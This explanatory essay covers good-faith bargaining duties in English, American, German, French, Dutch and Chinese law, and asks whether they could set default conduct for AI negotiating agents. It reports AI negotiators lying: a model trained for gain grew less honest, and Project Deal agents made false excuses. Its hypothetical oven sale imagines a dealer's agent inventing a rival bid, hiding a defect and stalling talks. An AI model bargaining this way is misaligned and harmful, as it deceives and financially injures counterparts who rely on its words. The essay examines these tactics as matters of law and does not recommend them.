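# Duties to bargain in good faith, and whether they could serve as a default for AI negotiators

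## What is a duty to bargain in good faith?

A duty to bargain in good faith is a legal duty that limits how people may treat each other while they negotiate. It differs from the more familiar duty to keep a contract once one exists. Good faith always includes honesty, and in some legal systems it also includes fair dealing, a looser standard that people can breach without lying. Civil-law codes, such as those of Germany and France, impose duties on negotiators before any contract exists, while the common law of England and the United States mostly does not. American labor law has separate rules for talks between employers and unions.

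These rules developed around human negotiators, but software now negotiates too. An AI negotiator is an AI agent that bargains for a person or firm, called its principal, and may be able to conclude the deal. The counterpart is the other side, which may be a person, a firm or another AI agent. Somebody has to decide how the agent treats the counterpart when the principal has given no instructions about this, and the law of negotiation is an obvious place to look for an answer.

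### The oven sale

Suppose a restaurant equipment dealer uses an AI agent to negotiate the sale of a used commercial oven. The owner of a small restaurant wants to buy it. The dealer would accept $6,800, and the oven is worth $9,500 to the restaurant owner if it works.

Each of these figures is a reservation price, the worst price a party would still accept. It usually depends on what the party could do elsewhere. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer could buy on the open market for $2 and the seller could sell there for $1. Any price in between leaves both better off than the market would. The difference between the two reservation prices is the bargaining surplus, which is $1 for the rice and $2,700 for the oven.

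If the oven sells at a price *p*, the dealer gains *p* − 6,800 and the owner gains 9,500 − *p*. The two gains add up to $2,700 whatever the price is. Haggling therefore only moves money between them, and the whole $2,700 is lost if the talks fail. An even split would put the price at $8,150. In a case this simple, that midpoint is the Nash bargaining solution, which Miceli-Barone and colleagues use as a yardstick for how one-sided a deal is.

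Each side knows its own limit but has to guess the other's. An owner who knew that the dealer would take $6,800 probably wouldn't offer $8,500. Both sides thus have a reason to hide their limits or lie about them, which can prevent trades that would benefit both. In 1983, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues recount, the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when both limits are private, no voluntary procedure that gives people a reason to be truthful can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade goes through.

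Talks can also fail because one side behaved badly, and the other side's loss can then be measured in two ways. Reliance loss is money wasted because a party trusted that a contract would follow. If the owner pays a plumber $2,400 to run a gas line that is useless without this particular oven, the reliance loss is $2,400. Expectation loss is the gain a party would have made had the contract been concluded and performed. If the $9,500 is what the oven is worth after the cost of connecting it, the owner would have gained $1,500 at a price of $8,000. The owner can prove the reliance loss with the plumber's bill. The expectation loss is harder to establish, and could be anything from nothing to $2,700, because it depends on a price that the parties had perhaps not yet agreed.

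### Four things a duty can govern

A law that requires people only to "negotiate in good faith" doesn't specify what they must do. The duty might concern whether their statements are true, which facts they volunteer, how they conduct the talks, or what terms they agree to.

A duty of truthfulness forbids false statements and, in stricter versions, accurate but misleading ones. A duty of disclosure also requires a negotiator to volunteer facts that the counterpart lacks. Miceli-Barone and colleagues grade AI bargainers on a scale that covers both: 0 for an outright lie, 1 for a misleading but technically true statement, 2 for withholding information without lying, 3 for being transparent while still pursuing one's own interest, and 4 for being fully helpful even against one's own interest. A plain ban on lying rules out only conduct that scores 0. A negotiator that always scored 4 would be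 of little use to its principal.

They built that scale for claims about one's own reservation price, which is the fact a bargainer has most reason to keep private. A legal system could treat facts about the goods differently, requiring the dealer to reveal a fault in the oven but letting it keep quiet about the $6,800.

Process covers whether a party turns up, answers offers, gives reasons and is actually trying to reach a deal. An honest agent can still fail on all of these, for instance by never replying. Labor law covers process in the most detail.

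A duty about the fairness of the terms applies to the bargain itself. At $9,400 the owner keeps only $100 of the $2,700, which is lopsided, yet the parties could reach that price without either of them lying. They could also settle exactly at the midpoint after one of them had lied. Fairer splits and honest talks therefore call for different rules, even if people use "good faith" for both.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

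An AI negotiator works for its principal, whose instructions typically cover what to buy or sell and within what limits, and may not mention the counterpart. A human salesperson given the same instructions also has habits of decency and some fear of being found out. An AI agent's habits depend on how its developer trained it, and training for results can make those habits worse. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model to maximize its own financial gain in bargaining, it got better deals and became less honest.

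The counterpart may also be outmatched. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI agents bargained on behalf of 69 employees over belongings the employees wanted to sell. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy and at what price. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without asking anyone for approval. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

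The company also ran three more versions of the market in parallel. In two of the four, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, while the median price in the market was $12. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides.

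The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods in a market that Anthropic had not made especially adversarial, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about commerce between firms. The result still matters for what a duty should cover, because a duty limited to truthfulness might not have helped the people who lost out. Anthropic's account doesn't attribute the gap to lying; the stronger model bargained better. Agents did make some false statements, but apparently for no gain. One excused a slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place.

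Rules about negotiation are mostly general, so a dealer does not obviously escape them by having an AI agent negotiate, although who is responsible for the agent's conduct is a separate question. Anthropic concluded that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet", which is too strong if it means that no law applies.

### Two senses of "default"

Lawyers and AI developers both talk about defaults, and they mean different things.

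In law, a default rule applies unless the parties validly choose another. If the dealer and the owner don't say where the oven changes hands, sales law supplies a place, but they are free to name a different one. A mandatory rule is one the parties cannot contract out of. For example, courts will generally not enforce a clause in which the owner agrees in advance to put up with fraud.

The default conduct of an AI negotiator is how it behaves unless its principal or the law directs otherwise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points" and contrasts them with hard rules, which neither users nor developers (the firms that build products on OpenAI's models) can override. Context alone can override some defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness.

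The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set a default that models should not mislead users, developers or third parties. The rule covered both deliberate untruths and deliberate silence, but it defined the forbidden kind of silence by its effect on the *user's* understanding. Much of the protection therefore depends on who the user is. If the dealer instructs an assistant that emails the restaurant owner, the dealer is the user and the owner is a third party. If the dealer instead puts a sales chatbot on its website, the owner is the user and the dealer is the developer, whose instructions outrank the user's. In one of the document's examples, a developer tells a chatbot to deflect questions about which model it runs on. The chatbot answers that it is not sure, and OpenAI counts this as correct, while warning that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies.

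OpenAI has since replaced that text with a version organized around five values, which it announced on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that honesty and transparency together make up one of these values, but that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that a user can still explicitly override the principles at the level truthfulness had in 2025.

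So both parties must agree to set aside a legal default, but the dealer alone can switch off an AI default of this kind, and the owner may never hear of it. The AI default would therefore protect a counterpart less than a legal default with the same content, even if models followed their rulebook fully. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet do so. A mandatory legal duty might do better. OpenAI explains that its hard rules include avoiding behavior that would violate laws, so an instruction to breach such a duty could conflict with a rule that the dealer cannot change.

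### Seven moves by the dealer's agent

Here are seven things the dealer's agent might do in the oven sale. Each is a separate version of the story, and the facts are otherwise the same.

1. **The invented rival.** The agent tells the owner that another restaurant has offered $9,000. No such offer exists. An owner who believes the story has to beat $9,000 or give up the oven, and by beating it keeps less than $500 of the $2,700.

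2. **The false limit.** The agent says that it cannot go below $8,500, when the dealer would accept $1,700 less. This is as untrue as the rival offer. It concerns the dealer's own reservation price, however, and most people who haggle expect to hear something of the sort.

3. **The silent fault.** One of the burners is defective and costs $1,100 to repair. The agent knows this, the owner does not ask, and the agent does not bring it up. With the fault, the oven is worth $8,400 to the owner, so the real surplus is $1,600. An owner who pays $8,500 ends up $100 worse off than with no deal at all.

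4. **The stalled talks.** The agent keeps the conversation going with questions and small concessions, although it does not mean to conclude. Meanwhile a competitor's sale ends, and the owner misses it. Every statement about the oven may have been accurate. What is wrong is the purpose of the talks, and purpose is hard enough to prove in a person. Miceli-Barone and colleagues caution that words such as "lying" and "believing" are metaphors when applied to a language model, so a court might have to look for the intention in the dealer's instructions.

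5. **The gas line.** The agent encourages the owner to get the kitchen ready, and the owner spends $2,400 on a gas line. Then the agent breaks off. The parties never signed anything.

6. **The unexplained offer.** The agent names one price, say $9,200, refuses to explain it and will not discuss another. Bargaining theory gives the dealer a motive: according to the work that Miceli-Barone and colleagues review, a party that knows the other's limit can use take-it-or-leave-it offers to capture most of the surplus.

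7. **The Friday deadline.** The agent learns that the restaurant must reopen on Friday and raises the price. It has told no lie and hidden no fault. With so little time to find another oven, the owner might rationally pay more than $9,500 to avoid a closed kitchen.

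## Why does the common law impose so few duties during negotiation?

The common law is the judge-made law of England and of the countries that inherited its legal system, including Australia and most of the United States and Canada. It generally lets either side walk away from negotiations without giving a reason, as long as there is no contract yet. Judges have defended this freedom mainly by arguing that bargaining is a contest and that a court could not reliably tell good-faith bargaining from bad. Both arguments appear in *Walford and others v Miles and another* (1992), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court.

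### Walford v Miles

Mr and Mrs Miles owned a photographic processing company in London and the building it occupied. One of the company's auditors had offered £1.9 million for both. In March 1987 two brothers named Walford, a solicitor and an accountant who knew nothing about photographic processing, agreed in principle to pay £2 million. The deal was "subject to contract", which in English practice means neither side is committed until there is a formal contract. The brothers thought they had found a bargain, since the sellers warranted that the company would have £1 million in cash at completion and earn at least £300,000 the following year.

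Mr Miles promised the brothers by telephone that if their bank confirmed by Friday that it would finance the purchase, he would end his talks with everyone else and consider no other offer. Lawyers call this a lock-out agreement. The bank's letter arrived in time, but the sellers withdrew ten days after that Friday. They sold to the auditors' company, which had raised its offer to the same £2 million. Mrs Miles explained that she and her husband doubted that they and their staff would get on with Martin Walford, the solicitor. If staff left, the company might miss the profit the couple had guaranteed. The trial judge found that Mr Miles had stayed in touch with the auditor all along.

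The brothers put the true value at £3 million and claimed the £1 million difference as an expectation loss. They had no contract of sale, so they argued that the lock-out contained an implied term requiring the sellers to keep negotiating with them in good faith for as long as the sellers wanted to sell. The trial judge ruled for the brothers, the Court of Appeal reversed him by two to one, and the House of Lords unanimously upheld the reversal.

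Lord Ackner, who wrote the only full opinion, called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". He held that each side may pursue its own interest as long as it makes no misrepresentations, and that it must be free to threaten to leave, or to leave, in the hope that the other will come back with better terms.

Lord Ackner also thought the duty too uncertain to enforce, because a seller would not know when he was allowed to withdraw. The brothers' lawyer said the seller needed a "proper reason", but conceded that even an irrational reason would do if the seller honestly held it. A court would then have to find out what the sellers had been thinking, and Lord Ackner did not see how it could.

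Lord Ackner accepted that a lock-out, a promise not to negotiate with anyone else, is enforceable if it lasts for a specified period and the other side gives something in return. Mr Miles had named no period. Lord Justice Bingham, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, would have held that the promise lasted for a reasonable time, which a party could not cut short by procuring "a bogus impasse". Lord Ackner replied that this would indirectly bring back the duty of good faith. The following year, in a case reported in The Independent, the Court of Appeal enforced a 14-day lock-out in a property sale, with Bingham on the panel.

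The brothers recovered none of the £1 million, but they did keep £700 for their reliance loss, the money they had wasted on the talks. The trial judge had awarded this sum after treating Mr Miles's promises as misrepresentations, and the sellers did not contest it before the Lords.

### Silence and careless negotiation

A negotiator who keeps quiet has usually done nothing unlawful either. The classic American authority is *Laidlaw v. Organ*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1817. Early one Sunday in February 1815, Hector Organ, a New Orleans merchant, learned that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. Soon after sunrise, he called on a firm he had been bargaining with the evening before, which had not yet heard the news. The firm asked whether there was any news that might raise the price of its tobacco. According to the firm's lawyer, Organ did not answer. He bought 111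 hogsheads (large barrels) for $7,544.69. The treaty raised the value of tobacco by 30 to 50 percent, or roughly $2,300 to $3,800 on this purchase, and the firm took the barrels back.

Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news, because a rule requiring disclosure would be difficult to keep "within proper limits" where both sides had equal access to the information. But Marshall added that neither party may say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other", and he ordered a new trial because a jury should have decided whether Organ had done that. The decision is therefore a weaker defense of silence than its reputation suggests. Organ's secret concerned the market rather than the tobacco itself, and he still had not clearly won, because he had kept quiet after a direct question.

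In *Martel Building Ltd. v. Canada* (2000), which reached the Supreme Court of Canada, a landlord sued the government for negligence, arguing that officials should have taken reasonable care of its interests during lease negotiations. A federal agency rented most of the landlord's office building in Ottawa, and the landlord wanted to renew the lease. The officials broke appointments and treated the landlord with what the judges called "casual contempt". When the landlord finally offered the rent it believed they wanted, $220 per square metre, they demanded that it settle all the remaining terms that same day, which it couldn't do. The government then put the lease out to tender and chose a competitor.

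The judges accepted that the two sides had a close enough relationship for a duty of care to arise, but refused to recognize one on policy grounds. They reasoned that negotiators often gain at each other's expense, so one side's loss need not make society poorer. A duty of care might force parties to reveal their bottom line, their motives and the information they had worked to gather. It would compensate people who had failed to look after their own interests or line up alternatives. It would also lead to more lawsuits and require courts to examine the details of failed talks, even though the law of fraud and duress already dealt with much misconduct.

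The first of these arguments fits haggling over a price better than talks that collapse, because the parties lose the whole surplus when talks collapse. The worry about the bottom line is more convincing, since the dealer could hardly bargain if it had to disclose the $6,800. But a duty to attend meetings would not require that disclosure. The Supreme Court of Canada left open whether Canadian law should recognize a duty to bargain in good faith, because the landlord had not argued the point before it.

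The landlord did have some rights in the tender. By inviting bids on stated terms, the government made a preliminary contract with everyone who bid, which included an implied promise to treat bidders fairly and equally. It broke that promise when it added $60,000 for a card-access system to the landlord's bid alone. The landlord recovered nothing because it would have lost the tender anyway. Still, officials who had been free to ignore the landlord during the talks owed it fairness once there was a formal procedure.

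### Lies, half-truths and hidden defects

Lord Ackner's proviso about misrepresentation is broad. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *Ollerman v. O'Rourke Co., Inc* (1980) describes three kinds of misrepresentation. In fraud, the speaker knows that a statement is untrue, or doesn't care whether it is, and wants the other side to act on it. In negligent misrepresentation, the speaker has failed to take ordinary care over the facts. Wisconsin also recognizes strict responsibility, which makes a speaker with a financial interest in the deal liable even for an honest mistake if the speaker necessarily ought to have known the truth. All three require an untrue statement of fact that the other party believed and relied on to its detriment.

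Silence is a misrepresentation only if there was a duty to speak. American courts often look for that duty in section 551 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body. A party who tells a half-truth must add whatever is needed to stop it from misleading. According to *§ 6.1.4 Negligent Nondisclosure*, even a careless omission can make a party liable if what they did disclose creates a false impression. Courts also make an exception for active concealment, such as covering up a defect or preventing an inspection.

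A party must also correct a statement that was true when made but no longer is. In a 1936 English case, a doctor selling his practice truthfully said that it took in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time the buyer signed a few months later, takings had dropped to £5 a week. The doctor had not mentioned the drop, and the Court of Appeal let the buyer cancel the contract.

Courts have disagreed more about hidden defects. In *Neil W. Swinton v. Whitinsville Savings Bank*, a 1942 Massachusetts decision, the seller of a house had kept quiet about termites. The court found no liability for "bare nondisclosure" and remarked that the law "cannot provide special rules for termites". In *Ollerman*, a developer sold a building lot for $12,600 without mentioning an underground well. The buyer uncapped the well while excavating and claimed more than $13,000 in extra costs. The Supreme Court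 of Wisconsin let his suit proceed but limited the duty to disclose to professional sellers of residential lots who deal with noncommercial buyers.

Section 551 itself requires disclosure of "facts basic to the transaction" if one side knows that the other is mistaken about them and would reasonably expect to be told. Its drafters distinguished basic facts from those that only influence the decision to buy. They observed that courts had mostly applied the rule where the silence was so extreme as to be "a form of swindling", but they expected the duty to grow. Section 551 probably would not require the dealer's agent to mention the $1,100 repair unless the owner asked, because an oven with one bad burner is still an oven and the restaurant owner is a commercial buyer.

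### Promises that invite reliance

A negotiator can also become liable by making a promise, even if no contract follows. Under the American doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise if the negotiator should have expected the other side to act on it, the other side did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court can limit the award to the money the other side lost by relying on the promise.

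In *Culpa in Contrahendo, Bargaining in Good Faith, and Freedom of Contract* (1964), Kessler and Fine used two disputes over building contracts to show how courts had changed. In the earlier one, a supplier mistakenly quoted too low a price for linoleum, then withdrew the quote after a contractor had used it in its own bid but before the contractor had accepted it. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the contractor, noting that it could have insisted on a contract before using the figure. Kessler and Fine doubted that this was always practical in the building trade. In the later case, the Supreme Court of California held a subcontractor to its mistaken bid. Justice Roger Traynor found an implied promise not to withdraw the bid, because the contractor's reliance on it was foreseeable.

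Both cases involved a definite offer, but *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 1965, did not. A supermarket chain told Joseph Hoffman, who ran a bakery, that $18,000 would be enough to get him a franchise store. On the chain's advice, he bought a small grocery to gain experience, then sold it, sold the bakery building and paid for an option on a site. The chain kept raising the amount it wanted from him until the talks broke down. The parties had never settled the size of the store or the terms of the lease, so there was no offer for Hoffman to accept. The court held that a promise could support promissory estoppel even if it was not complete enough to be an offer. It allowed Hoffman to recover his losses but not the profits he might have made from the franchise store. American courts have since mostly been cautious about going that far.

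In England, promissory estoppel can serve as a defense but does not by itself give a right to sue. The High Court of Australia went further in *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988). A retailer was negotiating to lease a building that the owner would construct for it. The retailer learned that the owner had knocked down the old building and begun work, but it kept silent while it reconsidered the deal, and then pulled out. The court held the retailer liable even though the parties had never exchanged contracts.

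### Agreements to negotiate

In England, *Walford* makes it difficult for parties to create a duty to negotiate in good faith by promising each other to do so. Lord Ackner's reasoning covered express promises too. He wrote that a bare agreement to negotiate "has no legal content". The brothers' lawyer had pointed him to an American appeal court that enforced a promise to negotiate in good faith in 1986. Lord Ackner replied that the American judges had confused that promise with a promise to use best endeavours, which English courts do enforce.

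The most influential American analysis came a year after that decision, in *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune* (1987). An insurer had committed itself to lend $76 million to the Tribune newspaper company, which accepted in a signed letter. After interest rates fell, Tribune refused to go on unless the loan allowed a certain accounting treatment, which the letter had not made a condition. Pierre Leval, a federal judge in New York, explained that a preliminary agreement can bind the parties in two ways. In what lawyers call a Type I agreement, they have agreed on everything except the formal document, so each can already insist on the deal itself. In a Type II agreement, they have settled the main terms and committed themselves to negotiate the rest in good faith. Those talks may fail even if both parties are honest, but neither may abandon them for no good reason or insist on conditions that contradict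 the settled terms. Leval put the loan in Type II and found that Tribune had broken its commitment.

This partly answers Lord Ackner's question about how a seller could know when to withdraw. A judge can compare the party's demands with the written terms and often need not guess at motives.

The Delaware case of *SIGA v. PharmAthene* shows how much can be at stake. SIGA owned a smallpox drug and was negotiating with PharmAthene, another drug company. They drew up a license term sheet marked non-binding. They also signed loan and merger agreements that each required them to negotiate a license in good faith, in line with the term sheet, if the merger failed. The drug's prospects then improved, and SIGA ended the merger. It now wanted $100 million up front instead of the $6 million in the term sheet.

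In 2013 the Delaware Supreme Court held that SIGA had breached its duty to negotiate in good faith, and that PharmAthene could recover its expectation loss because the trial judge had found that the companies would have agreed on a license if SIGA had not acted in bad faith. In 2015 the court upheld an award of about $113 million before interest, based on the profits PharmAthene would have made from the drug. The Walford brothers had also claimed a lost bargain, but they had no express promise to negotiate, and the court was unwilling to enforce such a promise.

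Other common-law courts have taken positions in between. In *Coal Cliff v Sijehama* (1991), the majority of an Australian appeal court accepted that a promise to negotiate in good faith can sometimes be binding, but found the promise in that case too vague. One judge would have rejected all such promises. In 2014, an English judge enforced a clause that required the parties to try friendly discussion for four weeks before arbitration. In South Africa, where the law mixes English and Roman-Dutch elements, the Supreme Court of Appeal held in *Southernport Developments (Pty) Ltd v Transnet Ltd* (2004) that an agreement to negotiate was certain enough because an arbitrator could settle whatever the parties failed to agree.

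### How well the reasons hold up

Kessler and Fine questioned whether the common law leaves negotiators as free as its judges claim. They compared it with the German doctrine of culpa in contrahendo, or "fault in contracting", under which careless or unfair conduct during negotiation can itself make a party liable. They found that American courts often reached similar results through misrepresentation, estoppel and implied contracts. One court held that the government, by inviting bids, implicitly promised to consider them honestly, so a firm that bid in a sham competition could recover the cost of preparing its bid, though not its lost profit. Other courts made life insurers pay the face amount of a policy when they took unreasonably long to process the application for it.

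However, they collected examples and did not count how often such claims succeed. They also did not find a match everywhere. American judges had written that silence can bind a party who ought to have spoken, but the pair reported that courts honored this principle mostly "in the breach". They did not oppose the freedom to withdraw, and thought courts had shown "good sense" in rejecting the idea that a party who breaks off negotiations arbitrarily must always compensate the other.

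E. Allan Farnsworth, a contract scholar at Columbia, reached a similar position in *Precontractual Liability and Preliminary Agreements* (1987). He described the traditional rule as "aleatory", meaning that each party gambles its time and expenses on the chance of a deal. He opposed replacing it with a general duty of fair dealing and thought that existing doctrines could handle most abuses if courts used them fully. Unlike Lord Ackner, he favored enforcing agreements to negotiate, but he would have limited damages to reliance loss because nobody can know whether the parties would have agreed, or on what terms. This is a good objection to awarding damages for the lost deal in most cases, but it was weaker in *SIGA*, where the companies had a detailed term sheet and the judge had found that they would have agreed.

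Lord Ackner's view of negotiation as a contest between the parties also has academic defenders. *Adam Smith and the Social Foundation of Agreement* argues that the court in *Walford* was right to assume that negotiators who have not stipulated good faith acted from self-interest, and that judges should read their agreements accordingly. This is a reason for courts to hesitate before adding a duty that nobody mentioned, but if anything it supports enforcing one that both sides wrote down.

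The two reasons therefore seem to justify rejecting a broad duty between strangers who have agreed on nothing. They seem weak as reasons not to enforce an express promise with terms or a time limit that a judge can check, and they don't justify tolerating lying, which Lord Ackner himself ruled out.

### Three of the agent's moves

**The invented rival (move 1)** is the easiest of the three. The agent's claim that another restaurant has offered $9,000 is a false statement of fact. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a Massachusetts court let a tenant sue a landlord who had made up a competing offer for the lease. Proving that a language model "intended" to deceive might be awkward, but negligent misrepresentation doesn't require intent, and under Wisconsin's strict responsibility it would be enough that the dealer ought to have known what offers it had. This assumes the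 agent's words count as the dealer's.

It is less certain what remedy the owner would get than that the lie was wrongful. Suppose the owner would have settled at $8,150 but paid $9,100 because of the lie. The owner is $950 worse off, but some American courts measure the loss from fraud by comparing the price with the value of the goods. If the oven is worth $9,100, as it may well be, those courts would find no loss. The owner could instead ask to undo the sale, but that would be little help because the owner still needs an oven.

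**The stalled talks (move 4)** would often go unpunished. The dealer may withdraw whenever it likes, and the Canadian judges in *Martel* told the landlord that it could have worked out that the other side wasn't serious. The owner's best chance is to show that the agent made a false statement about the dealer's intentions. Kessler and Fine argued that American courts could use misrepresentation or promissory estoppel against a party that negotiates only to string the other along. The owner would probably have such a claim if the agent wrote that the dealer wanted to close this week when its instructions were to keep the owner busy until the competitor's sale had ended. Those instructions would also be better evidence of purpose than courts usually get from a human negotiator. If the agent only asked questions and made small concessions, the owner would have little basis for a claim.

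A lock-out would not help the owner here, since it only stops the dealer from talking to other buyers. An express promise to negotiate in good faith might help in New York or Delaware, but few people would draft one for the sale of a used oven.

**Recovery for the gas line (move 5)** depends on what the agent said and which country's law applies. "You may want to get the kitchen ready" is advice, while "The oven is yours, go ahead with the gas line" is much closer to a promise. An American court that followed *Hoffman* could award the $2,400 for the second statement, but would be unlikely to add the $1,500 the owner hoped to gain by buying at $8,000. An Australian court might find for the owner even if the agent's words were weaker, provided the agent had watched the work go ahead and said nothing. In England the owner would probably have to show a misrepresentation, for example by proving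 that the dealer had already decided to sell to someone else. If the agent's first message had warned that nothing would bind the dealer until both sides signed, the owner's reliance would look less reasonable in all three countries, and the $2,400 would be much harder to recover.

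## What does the civil law require before a contract is made?

In civil-law countries, where private law rests on comprehensive codes, negotiators have legal duties once negotiations begin. Lawyers often discuss these duties as culpa in contrahendo ("fault in contracting"), a German doctrine that Kessler and Fine compared with American law. A negotiator can usually still leave without a deal, but one who misled the other side into relying on a deal, or hid something important, may have to pay for the resulting loss.

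### The gap that Jhering found

The German jurist Rudolf von Jhering set out the doctrine in an 1861 article. Suppose a buyer who wants one oven mistakenly writes ten on his order, and the seller ships all ten. If the mistake makes the contract void, the seller cannot sue for breach. A claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, would also fail, because nobody lied to the seller or damaged his property. Jhering argued that the careless buyer should still compensate the seller for his reliance loss, such as the cost of shipping, but not for the lost profit on the ten ovens.

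In *From Freedom of Contract to Forcing Parties to Agreement*, Kottenhagen (2006) sorts Jhering's cases into three groups: a party was legally incapable of contracting, nobody could perform the contract, or a party's consent was defective. None of these groups covers a party that simply drops out of talks.

German courts soon took the doctrine much further. In 1911 a woman went into a shop to buy linoleum, and an employee pulling out the roll she had chosen let two others fall on her and her child. Von Hein (2012), in *Culpa in Contrahendo*, explains that she had no good claim in tort because an employer could escape liability for an employee's carelessness by showing that it had chosen and supervised the employee properly. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, held that the shop and the customer already had a relationship similar to a contract. The shop was therefore liable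 for its employee under a contract-law rule that did not allow that defence. Later courts extended the protection to a visitor who slipped on a banana skin before any negotiation had started, and to a customer's child who slipped on a vegetable leaf.

Those accidents have little to do with bargaining, and von Hein reports that German comparative lawyers now generally regard them as tort cases in substance. German tort law has another gap that matters more to negotiators. It mainly protects people's bodies, property and similar rights, and usually doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the $2,400 the restaurant owner spent on a gas line.

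### The German claim, step by step

Germany did not add culpa in contrahendo to its Civil Code until 2002. It did so partly because the government thought other countries would find a codified doctrine easier to borrow. An owner who wanted the $2,400 back would have to base the claim on three sections of the code.

The owner first needs a legal relationship with the dealer. Under section 311(2), as translated in LawEuro's *Division 3. Contractual obligations* (2021), starting contract negotiations creates one, so haggling over the oven is clearly enough. Earlier contact can also create one if one party, with a possible contract in view, gives the other the opportunity to affect its interests.

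Section 241(2) then requires each party to take account of the other's rights and interests. The code doesn't list what this involves, so courts have worked out the duties, including duties to disclose and not to encourage false confidence in a deal. The owner must show that the dealer breached one of them, for example by showing that its agent presented the sale as certain when it was not.

Section 280(1) gives the owner a claim for damages. The dealer is liable only if it was at fault, which includes negligence, but the code reverses the usual burden of proof, so the dealer has to show that it was *not* at fault. Whether a machine can be at fault is a separate question. The owner must also prove that the breach caused the loss. An owner who would have installed the gas line anyway gets no damages for it.

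### When a party may walk away

In *Precontractual liability*, Hondius (1991) compared reports from many countries and found that parties generally have the right to withdraw from negotiations. Civil-law systems differ over the exceptions.

Kottenhagen describes two German decisions from the 1970s under which a party must pay reliance damages if it made the other believe that a contract would certainly follow and then refused without good reason or from ulterior motives. Mondaq's *The Purchase and Sale of Companies in Germany* advises that even an "irresponsible" withdrawal does not automatically create liability. Kottenhagen adds that the problem arises less often in Germany than elsewhere because German offers are normally irrevocable. Once the dealer has made a firm offer, the owner can usually secure the oven by accepting in time.

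French courts reached a similar position through tort law. In a 1972 case, a company was negotiating to buy an American machine for making cement pipes, and had gone to the United States at considerable expense to see such machines at work. The French distributor withheld information, ended the talks with a short telephone call and contracted with a competitor of the company, promising that competitor not to supply a similar machine to anyone else in the region for 42 months. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases, found the distributor's conduct wrongful.

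French legislators have since put the principle into the Civil Code. In Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker's official translation, *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*, Article 1112 leaves parties free to begin, continue and break off negotiations but requires them to act in good faith. Soulier Avocats' *Rupture des pourparlers d'une cession de fonds de commerce* lists several ordinary business reasons for leaving that courts have accepted, including economic considerations and an unfavourable audit. But according to Simmons & Simmons' *Pre contractual negotiations*, if the talks have already given the counterpart a reasonable expectation of a deal, leaving abruptly without any reason can be a breach even if nobody meant harm.

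The best-known French decision has facts much like those of *Walford v Miles*. In the spring of 1997, the company Alain Manoukian began talks to buy all the shares in another company, Stuck. By late September the two sides had a draft agreement, and in October Manoukian accepted the changes that Stuck's shareholders wanted. On November 10 the shareholders promised their shares to a third company, Les Complices. They let Manoukian believe that only the absence of Stuck's accountant was delaying the signing, and Manoukian sent them a new draft on November 13. It learned of the promise to Les Complices on November 24.

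The Cour de cassation (2003) upheld an award of 400,000 francs, about €61,000, against the shareholders. Unlike the Walford brothers, Manoukian needed no lock-out agreement to win. The rival buyer was not liable, even though it had promised to cover any damages the shareholders might have to pay for breaking off the talks. The court held that a buyer may conclude a deal even if it knows about someone else's negotiations, unless it means to do harm or uses fraud.

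Article 1337 of the Italian Civil Code likewise requires good faith in negotiations. Italian courts generally hold a party liable for leading the other to reasonably believe that a contract would follow and then breaking off the talks without just cause.

Dutch law goes furthest. In *Plas v Valburg* (1982), a construction firm had bid to build a municipal swimming pool. The mayor and aldermen of Valburg approved its plans, but the town council still had to agree. A council member then obtained a cheaper bid, and the town dropped the firm. Dutch lawyers drew three stages from the Supreme Court's ruling. At first, either side may leave the negotiations without paying anything. Later, a party may still leave but must pay some or all of the other side's costs. In the final stage, it may not leave, and if it does, the court can award the profit the other side would have made. A year later, the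 Supreme Court accepted that a judge could also order an unwilling party to keep negotiating. Kottenhagen knew of no other country where this was possible.

In 2005, however, the Dutch Supreme Court stressed in *CBB v JPO* that a party is free to break off negotiations unless doing so would be "unacceptable", in particular because the other side justifiably expected a contract. Judges must also consider the departing party's interests and how far it created that expectation. Tjittes (2016) notes that unforeseen circumstances can justify leaving even after a party has led the other to count on a deal.

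Chinese law has no separate test for breaking off negotiations. Article 500 of the Civil Code carries forward Article 42 of the 1999 Contract Law, which *Culpa in Contrahendo in Chinese Contract Law* (Han, 2014) sets out. Under that rule, a party is liable for negotiating in bad faith under the pretense of seeking a contract, for deliberately concealing important facts or giving false information, and for any other conduct contrary to good faith. A party that withdraws is liable for doing so only if the withdrawal fits the first or last of these grounds.

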